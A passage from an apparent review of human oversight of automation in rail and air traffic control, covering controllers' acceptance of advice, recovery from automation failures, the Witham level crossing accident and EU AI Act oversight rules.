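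The study also offers little evidence that pressure from managers or colleagues explains differences in use. Balfe and colleagues chose the centres partly for their reputations, including one where signallers reportedly used the automation a great deal and one where they reportedly used it little. At the centre reputed for high use, signallers spent an average of 4 per cent of their time intervening at one desk and 13 per cent at the other, the highest average of all eight desks. At the centre reputed for low use, the figures were 9 and 12 per cent. Three sessions per desk are too few to rule out the influence of a local culture, but a centre's reputation seems to be a poor guide to how much its signallers intervene.

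### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In air traffic control, a tool's advice can be safe but differ from what the controller would have done. Westin uses the term "strategic conformance" for how closely a tool's apparent way of solving problems resembles the operator's own. Earlier projects had tried to build software that solved conflicts as controllers do, but their developers could never be sure that it matched a particular person. Westin, working with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst, avoided this problem by not using conflict-solving software.

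Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first worked a series of two-minute traffic scenarios by hand. Each scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, which the controller could resolve by changing a heading, a speed or both. The researchers created variants of four basic scenarios by rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points, so each controller unknowingly solved the same conflict four times.

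Two weeks later, the controllers returned to test what they believed was an automated adviser. In half the cases, its advice replayed the controller's own solution to that conflict. In the other half, it was a colleague's solution, which also worked but involved a different aircraft, type of instruction or direction of turn. The advice stayed on screen for 15 seconds. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

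| Result | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in complex traffic and 57.0 per cent in simpler traffic, perhaps because they had less time to evaluate it in complex traffic. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean only that controllers are busy.

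Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. Prejudice against machines could explain this, but so could ordinary inconsistency. For example, a controller might prefer solution A to a conflict on 76 per cent of occasions and solution B on the rest, always accept advice that matches their current preference, and accept the alternative 32 per cent of the time. That controller would reject about 25 per cent of replays, which is the observed rate, without any prejudice against machines.

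Chance that the earlier solution matches the present preference = 0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.635

Own solution accepted = 0.635 + 0.365 × 0.32 ≈ 75%

Other solution accepted = 0.365 + 0.635 × 0.32 ≈ 57%

A good fit isn't evidence that controllers think this way, because the two percentages are invented and can be adjusted to match the results. But it does show that a bias against machines isn't needed to explain the results. The instructions may also have encouraged rejections, since the researchers told controllers that the advice would always work but might not be the best solution, and invited them to find their own.

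Westin's later studies make inconsistency more plausible. Across three experiments, controllers were consistent about the broad plan, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, but not about details such as the direction and size of a turn. In another test, five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a colleague or software. They preferred the colleague in the questionnaire, but their decisions in the simulator showed no such preference, and they sometimes accepted advice they disagreed with. Five people are too few to rule out a bias, though the British signallers showed a similar gap between stated opinion and behaviour.

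The benefit of matching advice is also less certain than the Shannon figures suggest. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) repeated the comparison with nine trainees in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*. The trainees also accepted matching advice more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Advice from trained models

A working tool has to predict how a controller would solve a new conflict, because it has no past solution to replay. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested this approach in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* with 34 Italian and Swedish controllers, and analysed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six versions of each of six scenarios. Some weeks later, they received three kinds of advice on two of those scenarios. Personal advice followed the controller's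 own pattern, group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions, and optimised advice came from a model that ignored controllers' preferences and aimed for safe separation with short detours.

| Test | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Higher for optimised than for personal or group |
| Italy, scenario B | No overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | Higher for personal and optimised than for group |
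| Sweden, scenario B | Higher for personal and group than for optimised |

Personal advice did well in Sweden but did worse than optimised advice in one of the Italian tests, so the paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable is too general. The personal advice was also not really machine learning, because the researchers themselves worked out each controller's pattern from the records. Six solutions per scenario were too few to train a stable model for each person. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left.

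The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early and left 6.6 to 7.7 nautical miles between the aircraft, where the usual minimum is 5. In Sweden it came later than most controllers would have acted and left more than 10 miles. Controllers generally responded better to optimised advice when it left a margin close to the one they normally chose. With the fullest explanation in Italian scenario B, half of the controllers whose preferences were closest to the advice left the advised separation unchanged. Those with more distant preferences typically changed it by about 2.6 miles. A tool may not need to copy a controller's whole style if matching the preferred margin achieves most of the benefit.

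### Explanations and comparisons with colleagues

Explaining advice may not make operators more likely to accept it, even if understanding is what lets signallers leave automation alone. Westin and colleagues presented the same advice with a heading line only, with a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, or with the diagram and a written reason stating the intended separation. More explanation had no significant overall effect, and acceptance and agreement tended to fall slightly. The researchers argue persuasively that a controller who can see that the software is aiming for a separation of 10 miles, and who prefers 7, has a reason to change the advice.

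The acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps controllers make better decisions. Suppose 80 of 100 pieces of advice are good. Controllers without an explanation accept 60 good ones and 15 bad ones, while controllers with one accept 66 good ones and 4 bad ones. Acceptance falls from 75 to 70 per cent, but the number of correct decisions, counting both good advice accepted and bad advice rejected, rises from 65 to 82.

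The kind of explanation also matters. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general, from local ones, which give the reasons for a single prediction. The British signallers had built up something like a global explanation over years of watching the software, whereas SHAP values for a single decision provide only a local one.

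Sobrie and Verschelde's 2024 study examined decision support for human-machine interaction in railway control rooms. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, report that the tool combined SHAP values, personalised explanations and views that compare an operator with peers. The interviews covered whether the explanations were relevant, how they affected trust and understanding, and whether users found the system fair, reliable and transparent. Mancuso and colleagues cite the study for the view that explanations, perceived accuracy and reasons for the advice are essential to trust. Interviews are good evidence of what users value, but they cannot show whether operators rely on the tool more or use better judgement about when to rely on it.

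Comparison with peers shows operators what others do, whereas strategic conformance repeats their own habits. A controller who leaves automatic route setting on for half the trains might learn that colleagues leave it on for four in five under similar conditions. This could reveal a useful way of working, but it could also put pressure on a controller who had good reasons for intervening, especially if the comparison doesn't account for something the controller can see, such as an unreliable set of points.

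### What Swedish controllers expect

Most experiments on advice last a few hours, so controllers' views of tools they use every day are a useful supplement. Svensson and Rönnberg, in *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*, report a survey of 113 Swedish controllers with about 21 years' experience on average. The controllers rated being able to trust automation and take control from it at any time as most important. They also wanted to know the reasons for its suggestions and decisions. They welcomed suggestions to choose from but were much less willing to let software decide without them.

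These ratings describe the tools that controllers want. Almost anyone would agree that they should be able to trust automation, so the high score is weak evidence of whether controllers trust the tools they have. The written answers also conflict. One controller refused to become a monitor of the system, while another wrote "Just let me monitor".

*User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control* (Svensson and Peukert, 2022) used the same survey, plus workshops with 35 controllers. The survey respondents expected more automation, a higher workload, less safety and poorer situation awareness in future. But they valued existing tools, particularly those that detect conflicts, and some wanted software to take over routine clearances.

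The workshops help explain the pessimism. "It seems to work, but in reality, we make it work," one controller said. Some false alerts were so frequent that they numbed controllers to warnings. Wickens and colleagues found that cross-checking made a high rate of false alarms tolerable, but the Swedish controllers said they often double-checked the system's information and that this added to their workload.

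Controllers' forecasts about automation may affect how they receive it, though they are not measurements of what it will do. CANSO, the trade association for air navigation providers, reports that successful automation requires transparent policies, clear limits on use and controllers' involvement in design. The American controllers' union was not involved in designing SMART.

### Whether tools should adapt to each operator

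The main evidence for adapting tools to personal preference is the Shannon experiment, where a better match raised acceptance by 18 percentage points and shortened response times by a second. The case is strongest when several solutions are equally safe and there is no objective way to choose the best. Advice to turn right then only creates a disagreement with a controller who would have solved the conflict with a left turn.

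The argument for adapting advice to an operator's preferences is much weaker where one solution is clearly better. On a railway, a supervisor can at least compare the delay that two train orders would cause, and a signaller's preference for one is a poor reason to recommend it. Operators also have to work together, and advice adapted to the radar controller might surprise the planner in the next seat. Westin notes that air traffic controllers work in pairs with frequent handovers, and that their training tries to harmonise how they work.

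Westin suggests that advice matching a controller's own approach may help most when a tool is new and controllers have yet to accept it, so the benefit may be temporary. Such advice can also raise trust without making the tool more accurate, which Westin treats as an ethical problem. A modest form of adaptation, such as letting controllers set a preferred separation margin within safe limits, would avoid much of this difficulty, and Westin and colleagues propose it for further research.

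An objection to personal tools is that they would entrench bad habits, since a controller's preferred solution can be the worse one. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, from the same project as the Italian and Swedish tests, unintentionally illustrates the danger when it describes software that matches the controller as "doing the right thing" and software that does not as "doing a strange thing".

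In the earlier example, a personal tool could strengthen the controller's habit. The controller prefers solution A on 76 per cent of occasions, so the tool always recommends A. On the other 24 per cent, the controller prefers B but accepts A in 32 per cent of those cases. The records now show A in 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.32, or 84 per cent of cases, and a model retrained on them would recommend A with even higher confidence. If B is slightly safer, the tool has made the controller's work slightly worse, even though the controller accepts most of its recommendations.

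No experiment described here followed controllers for long enough to test this. The objection is plausible, but it applies to tools that copy everything an operator does. A designer could exclude poor solutions from the training data, or have the tool show an alternative whenever it is clearly better than the operator's usual choice.

The claim that personal tools would make operators harder to replace has less support. A newcomer would have no profile, and 36 solved conflicts were too few to build one, so the tool might be less helpful in the first months. But it could use the group model in the meantime, and operators sometimes welcomed the group's advice as much as personal advice. A detailed record of how an expert solves conflicts could even make that expert easier to replace, if the employer used it to train newcomers or automate the work. The outcome would depend largely on who owns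 the profile and what the employer is allowed to do with it.

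## Whether operators notice and recover from automation failures

An operator who relies on a tool because it is usually right will sometimes rely on it when it is wrong. To prevent harm, the operator then has to notice the error, understand the situation, take over the task and act in time. Most research on this comes from laboratories and process plants, and only a few of the experiments involved professional traffic controllers.

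### From error to recovery

An operator recovers from a failure if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time available

Suppose conflict-detection software misses two aircraft that will come too close to each other in 240 seconds. The table compares a controller who has been searching for conflicts with one who has been relying on the software's alerts. All figures are invented.

| Stage | Searching | Relying on alerts |
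|---|---|---|
| Noticing the two aircraft | 90 s | 160 s |
| Understanding how they will meet and what else is nearby | 20 s | 50 s |
| Choosing an instruction, giving it and waiting for the aircraft to turn | 50 s | 60 s |
| Total | 160 s | 270 s |

The second controller is 30 seconds too late, although only the first stage took much longer. A signaller often has more time, because trains can wait at a red signal.

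Operators take longer to notice a reliable tool's failures because they check it less often. Checking less is partly sensible, since checking everything would cancel the tool's benefit. Psychologists call it complacency when people check less than the tool's error rate warrants. A related problem, automation bias, is letting the tool's output replace one's own search for information. It can lead to errors of omission, such as missing a conflict because no alert sounded, and errors of commission, such as following advice that turns one aircraft towards another. Busy operators may be especially prone to errors of commission, since the Shannon controllers accepted more advice in complex traffic.

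Operators take longer to understand what is happening when their picture of the traffic is out of date, as it was for the Maastricht controller who overlooked an automated aircraft. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, drivers of automated cars have less situation awareness than manual drivers if they turn to other tasks.

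Operators who notice a failure still respond more slowly, or wrongly, when their skills have faded or never developed. Bickell gives the example of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The crew knew at once that it had disengaged, but the inexperienced co-pilot did not know how to react, and the pilot, returning from a rest, could not make sense of the instruments in time. All 228 people on board died.

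### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the operator's job harder by removing the easy parts of it. The argument has six main premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After long enough spent monitoring, the first may perform like the second.
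3. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often.
4. It requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.
5. People cannot watch effectively for rare events. Even a highly motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour if very little happens.
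6. A person cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer is faster and takes more into account.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but are unlikely to have either.

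The paper's argument is based on earlier research and industrial experience, mostly in process plants, and some of its premises fit transport better than others. The half-hour limit applies to displays where very little happens. A signaller's screen usually shows moving trains, and the British signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed still stepped in from time to time. The limit is a greater concern on a quiet night shift, when operators may already have too little to do.

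The sixth premise seems even more relevant to trained models, which have no written rules to check. However, an operator can often judge a result without following the reasoning. A controller does not need to know why software chose a heading to see that it leaves two aircraft ten miles apart. Bainbridge also suggested that people could judge whether a decision was acceptable. Judging is harder when the result takes an hour to appear, as it may when software changes the order of trains.

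Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack manual skills. Those monitoring automated plants in 1983 relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand. Studies of today's experienced operators may therefore overestimate how well people will recover from failures in 20 years.

### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument by combining 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated. A design counted as more automated if it did more at a given stage of the task, or if it also covered later stages, such as choosing what to do. They then calculated how consistently each result rose or fell with automation, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

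τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

For example, an experiment with four designs has six pairs to compare. If performance after a failure is worse with the more automated design in five of those pairs and better in one, τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. Onnasch and colleagues averaged the τ values across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
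| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and hurt after it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

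The evidence that automation improves routine performance is strong (p < 0.001). The harm after automation fails is also statistically significant (p = 0.03), but only five of the nine experiments found it. The result for situation awareness is borderline. The evidence that automation reduces workload is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.05, but its t-value of −1.28 from 12 experiments corresponds to about 0.11. Two of those experiments found that workload rose substantially with automation.

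The second row of the table is also limited to complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand, so it mainly measures how well they took over. Onnasch and colleagues counted cases where people missed errors or followed wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness instead. Those cases are probably more relevant to a trained model, which can keep producing plausible but wrong output.

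Tau measures how consistent an effect is and not how large it is, so a designer cannot weigh +0.51 against −0.34. That decision requires the actual benefits and costs. If automation gains b each time it works, loses c each time it fails, and fails with probability p, it is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p) × b > p × c, which is the same as p < b / (b + c)

Suppose software saves two minutes of delay whenever it handles a junction well and adds 398 minutes whenever it fails and the signaller recovers slowly. The software reduces total delay only if it fails less than once in 200 times. If training halved the delay from each failure to 199 minutes, the software could fail up to about once in 100 times and still reduce total delay.

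Onnasch and colleagues also examined six experiments comparing designs that only analysed information with designs that recommended or took action. The average τ for performance after failure was −0.90, which suggests that operators recover much worse once software chooses for them. If so, automatic route setting carries more of this risk than the Belgian workload forecast, which leaves every decision to the supervisor. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so this is a promising hypothesis that is not yet settled enough to be a design rule.

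Most participants were students. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with air traffic controllers found no consistent effect of more automation on any measure. This may mean experts cope better, or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of real operators in complex settings is a drawback of the analysis.

### The dispute over nuclear crews

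Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the pattern with licensed nuclear power crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict. The expected effects on workload and on performance after failure did not appear.

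Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure was in a plant valve, not in the software that guided crews through the procedures, and software that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a valve failure. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings were important, a question crews could answer from general knowledge without knowing the current readings. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. Crews also reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

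The first objection is the most persuasive, and the distinction behind it applies directly to transport. When Balfe and colleagues closed a platform in their London simulator, the route-setting software still worked. The signallers' good results under automation therefore show that software can help with a disruption, but not that signallers would notice if the software itself failed. With machine learning, a disruption and a software failure may happen together, because forecasts are least reliable during rare disruptions.

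Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from simple tasks do not predict what will happen in complex work. This is a good reason not to apply the student experiments directly to a control room, but it is also a reason not to apply their own nuclear plant experiment directly to a signalling centre. Both sides want more studies with professional operators in realistic settings.

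### AI advice in a chemical control room

Newer evidence on machine learning tools comes from a simulated formaldehyde plant. One research group ran the experiments and reported them in several papers, so the papers do not independently confirm one another. The participants were mostly chemical engineering students, and none controlled traffic.

The plant's AI adviser has two parts. The first uses expert knowledge and the physics of the plant to identify a fault and suggest what to do. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, to recommend an exact setting. The operator decides whether to follow the advice.

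In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report that the adviser improved performance and reduced workload, but warn that situation awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the adviser.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 graduate students who worked with or without the adviser. Each dealt with three plant failures lasting 15 to 18 minutes. Those with the adviser reacted and recovered faster, set the controls more accurately and reported less workload. They also opened fewer displays, and eye tracking indicated that they looked more at the advice and less at the written procedures. But the consequences for the plant, such as shutdowns and overheating, were nearly the same in both groups.

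The paper contradicts itself about situation awareness. Its abstract, like that of an earlier version, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, reports that the adviser increased awareness, but in the results, the group with the adviser scored lower on both measures. The results are more reliable than the abstract, although both measures are questionable. The formula printed for one subtracts the attention a person has available from the attention the task demands, so a lower score could mean that the task was easier. Participants who faced more alarms tended to score higher on the other measure, and those with the adviser faced fewer alarms.

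It is also unclear whether over-reliance explains the lower scores. Among the participants with the adviser, those who followed its advice most closely tended to score higher on the second measure. Perhaps people who understood the plant could see that the advice was good.

The researchers treated the recommended settings as ideal, so the experiment shows how people work with good advice but not whether they would notice bad advice. A direct test would give each participant a single wrong recommendation after a long run of good ones, because people often miss the first failure and are more alert afterwards.

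*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the experiment, with 92 participants in four equal groups. One group had basic displays, and the others had progressively more support: prioritised alarms, then on-screen procedures, then the AI adviser. In the hardest failure, which set off a flood of alarms, participants with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than those with basic displays. In the two easier failures, error rates did not differ significantly. Simple software can therefore help people respond by making the important alarm easier to see, without recommending what they should do.

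### The level crossing at Witham

In experiments, one person usually has a chance to catch an automation failure. At Witham, where a train killed a cyclist on 24 January 2013, the automation had been working poorly for years and nobody in the control room knew. In *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing, Witham, Essex* (2014), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) traced the problem to two causes.

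The crossing had red and green lights for pedestrians and cyclists, and the lights had to turn red at least 40 seconds before the fastest train arrived. Trains that stopped at Witham station, 700 metres away, needed separate timing because the lights would otherwise stay red while passengers got on and off. Engineers therefore gave signallers a "stopping" and a "non-stopping" setting. With the "stopping" setting, the signalling system held the train at a red signal in the platform and waited 75 seconds before turning the crossing lights red.

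Some signallers used the "non-stopping" setting for every train from London because drivers who were running late sometimes asked for a clear run through the station. These signallers also did not want to send a train towards a red signal unnecessarily, in case the driver failed to stop. RAIB found no evidence that anyone had trained or briefed signallers on the "stopping" setting between 1996 and the accident.

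The second cause was that the automatic route-setting software was programmed to set the route ahead only after a stopping train had reached the platform. The designer apparently meant this to keep the crossing lights from turning red too early, but overlooked the delay already in the signalling system, which worked only if the route was set before the train reached the platform. Because the software set it afterwards, the lights turned red immediately, while passengers were still boarding.

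| Train and method of control | How long the lights were red before the train arrived |
|---|---|
| Non-stopping train at full speed | About 40 seconds |
| Stopping train, with the route set ahead by the signaller | About 44 seconds |
| Stopping train, with the route set by the software | At least 1½ minutes |
| Stopping train, with the "non-stopping" setting | At least 3½ minutes |

After the accident, Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, told signallers to use the right setting for each train. This shortened the closures for stopping trains, but only to between 1½ and 3½ minutes, because the software still had the faulty rule. In a later presentation on the accident's lessons, Network Rail (2016) noted that the automatic and manual "stopping" controls "differed and conflicted".

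The signallers would probably not have discovered the problem by being more attentive. They worked in London, almost 40 miles away, and the crossing had no telephone from which users could complain. Railway staff who visited the crossing to assess its risk believed the lights were working as designed, and RAIB found no evidence that any of them had timed the lights.

The people who used the crossing knew about the long waits. RAIB watched 56 users one evening after the signallers changed their practice. Seven crossed against the red light, all during the longest closure, which lasted 4 minutes 39 seconds. When a warning usually comes long before the danger, people learn to judge the danger for themselves, much as operators do with a tool that gives too many false alarms.

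It is less certain that the long closures contributed to the death. The train that hit the cyclist was not due to stop at Witham, and the lights had been red for only about 45 seconds, close to the intended time. The long closures could therefore have contributed only by leading the cyclist, who had used the crossing for about six years, to take red lights less seriously. RAIB considers this possible but not established. It was also dark, and the train's headlight was hard to pick out among the station lights. Since 2003, Network Rail had considered replacing the crossing with a bridge, but it had not built one.

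### Practice in manual control

Bainbridge argues that unused skills fade, and her simplest remedy is for operators to control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Operators may welcome this. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to manual control.

None of the transport experiments described here measured whether regular practice improves recovery months later. Practice can also delay trains, as the London signallers kept to the timetable less well by hand than with automatic route setting. A control room could limit the delays by scheduling practice for quiet periods, which would also give underloaded operators something to do. However, setting routes for a few punctual trains is poor preparation for a failed junction at rush hour.

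Maastricht plans to divide flights between controllers and automation, which would give controllers practice as part of the job. The Delft experiments lasted only a session or two, so they could not test whether controllers kept their skills.

### Failure drills

Simulators let operators practise handling failures that are too rare or too dangerous to rehearse on live traffic. Bainbridge suggests rehearsing some responses until they are automatic, because this gives the operator time to work out what is wrong. A signaller might practise stopping the software from setting routes in one area, holding the approaching trains at signals, and only then looking for the cause.

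Trainers cannot simulate unanticipated faults, so Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice with real failures.

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues does not show whether drills work, because none of the 18 experiments included failures in the training. Participants who had already seen the automation fail might have recovered better. Drills for a machine learning tool should include plausible wrong advice as well as breakdowns, which are easy to notice. Trainers should introduce these errors only in a simulator, because Bainbridge warns that making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in it.

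### Displayed uncertainty

A tool that marks uncertain recommendations can help operators focus their checks on those most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the tool marks 100 as uncertain, including 35 of the wrong ones. An operator who carefully checks those 100 will catch 35 errors, compared with an average of five from checking 100 at random.

But the marks may discourage the operator from checking anything else. If 200 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong during an unusual disruption, and the tool still marks only 100 as uncertain, an operator who checks only those 100 can catch no more than half of the errors. The marks help only if the tool's uncertainty rises when its accuracy falls, and a model trained without examples of such a disruption may assign high confidence to wrong recommendations.

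NASA training slides on automation suggest that transparency can reduce the problems that follow a failure by supporting situation awareness. This is plausible, but transparency covers many things, from showing the tool's goal to showing its confidence. The experiments by Westin and colleagues measured whether explanations made controllers agree with advice, not whether explanations helped them catch wrong advice.

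Bainbridge argues that automation should fail obviously. A control system that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until the system can no longer compensate. Route-setting software could similarly hide a slow set of points by repeatedly diverting trains around it. Trains would still run, and the signaller might not investigate until the alternative routes were full. An alert about the unusual number of diversions would reveal the problem earlier.

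### Keeping the operator involved

When recovery matters most, Onnasch and colleagues recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The experiment by Mercer and colleagues offers some support, since controllers resolved conflicts faster when they had found the conflicts themselves. But keeping people involved gives up the benefit the machine would have provided in routine operation, and the meta-analysis identified no degree of automation that gives this benefit without the risk of poorer recovery.

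Operators' involvement also has to require thought. Bainbridge notes that plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. Approving a recommendation with one click could become just as automatic. Choosing between two workable solutions would require the operator to look at the traffic, and the Swedish controllers surveyed by Svensson and Rönnberg welcomed suggestions to choose from. But choosing takes longer than clicking, and Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because people had to check the computer and still make the decisions themselves.

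None of these remedies would have revealed the problem at Witham. The signallers could have practised manual control, rehearsed failures and approved every route without learning how long the crossing lights stayed red, because finding that out required someone to time the lights at the crossing.

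## Who checks the tools and who is responsible

Operators cannot catch every mistake, as the crossing at Witham showed. An organisation that relies on them to catch a tool's mistakes has to work out which ones they can catch and make someone else responsible for the rest. That could be the developer, the control room's safety staff or a regulator. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides some of these duties among them, but most of its rules for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027.

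### What an operator needs to overrule a tool

To oversee a tool, an operator needs the authority to refuse its advice, enough time to check that advice, information about what the tool is doing, and the skill to judge it. An operator who lacks any one of these cannot make up for it with the other three. For example, if a change takes effect in five seconds and an air traffic controller is talking to a pilot for the next ten seconds, the controller cannot veto it, even with 20 years' experience and a clear display.

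Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table compares the four conditions with the article's wording, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Condition | In a control room | Closest requirement in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The operator can reject advice without permission or fear of punishment | The person can disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
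| Information | The operator sees what the tool intends and why | The person can interpret the output correctly |
| Skill | The operator could solve the problem unaided and knows where the tool is weak | The person understands the system's capacities and limits, and is aware of automation bias |
| Time | The check fits into the time before the advice takes effect | None |

The article does not explicitly say that people overseeing a system need time to check it, but a regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee it otherwise. The article also requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. That suits a railway, where trains can wait at red signals, but stopping an air traffic tool is safe only if the controller can handle the traffic without it.

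The employer has duties too. Article 26 of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This support could reasonably include enough staff.

### Eighty minutes of checking in an hour

Suppose a tool makes 40 recommendations an hour, and a proper check of each takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 80 minutes of every hour. An operator with no other work could check 30 of them, and one who needs half the hour for telephone calls and watching trains could check 15. The share an operator can check is

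Share checked = A / (n × c)

where A is the time available, n the number of recommendations and c the time each check takes. Here it is 30 / (40 × 2), or 37.5 per cent.

If two of the 40 recommendations each hour are wrong and the operator chooses which to check at random, the operator will check 0.75 of the wrong ones on average. If the operator approves the rest unread, the other 1.25 take effect. Over eight hours, the operator will have formally approved an average of ten wrong recommendations.

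The tool is formally advisory because nothing happens without the operator's approval, but in practice it decides 25 of the 40 cases. The operator could check every recommendation before approving it, but trains would then wait, and the pressure to approve without checking would grow with the delay.

Two minutes would be far too long to check some advice. In the Shannon experiment, controllers responded to a suggested solution in five or six seconds on average. At five seconds each, 40 responses take just over three minutes. Two minutes is more plausible for checking a new order of trains whose effects appear an hour later. A control room therefore has to measure its own checking times during busy spells. If ten of the 40 recommendations arrive within ten minutes, checking them at two minutes each takes 20 minutes, whatever the hourly average.

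To close the gap, the control room could limit the number of recommendations the tool makes, make each one quicker to check, or split the checking among three operators with half an hour each. It can also use its records to see whether operators are doing the checks. If a check takes two minutes and most approvals come after four seconds, operators are skipping most of the checks.

The European Commission describes similar cases outside transport control. In one, a ride-hailing company's algorithm sets drivers' pay, and although human oversight exists formally, appeals rarely change the result. In another, a public administration uses software to assign new civil servants to posts. Candidates can appeal, but staff rely on the software's list to finalise the placements.

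### Which transport tools the AI Act covers

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include some in infrastructure and employment. It can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

The infrastructure uses in Annex III include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, but not rail or air traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes. The category applies only if the user is a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems that a member state has identified as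 critical. A company that remotely assists driverless taxis would therefore not be covered automatically.

The guidelines date from May 2026, and in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance is excluded unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A translation tool for control centres and drivers, one of the Commission's high-risk examples, would probably still qualify even if it were considered user assistance, because a mistranslated instruction could put people in danger.

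Rail and aviation products mostly come under their own laws. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in products on a separate list in Annex I, which includes rail equipment and some aviation products. Instead, the Act amends the sector laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* reproduces these amending clauses, including Article 106 on railways and Article 108 on civil aviation. The July regulation extended Article 108 to more parts of aviation law.

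This separate treatment depends on the product, not the workplace. If a signalling centre uses a tool that counts as worker management under Annex III, the Act's full set of high-risk duties applies. Software that forecasts a signaller's workload could therefore be subject to more duties under the Act than software that sets routes. The difference makes some sense because signalling equipment, unlike office software, already has to pass safety approval.

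| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on emotion recognition at work |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including road traffic and worker management |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I, apart from those left to sector laws |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

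The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Other systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a model on a new year of traffic data would count as such a change, though it can alter the model's behaviour as much as new code would.

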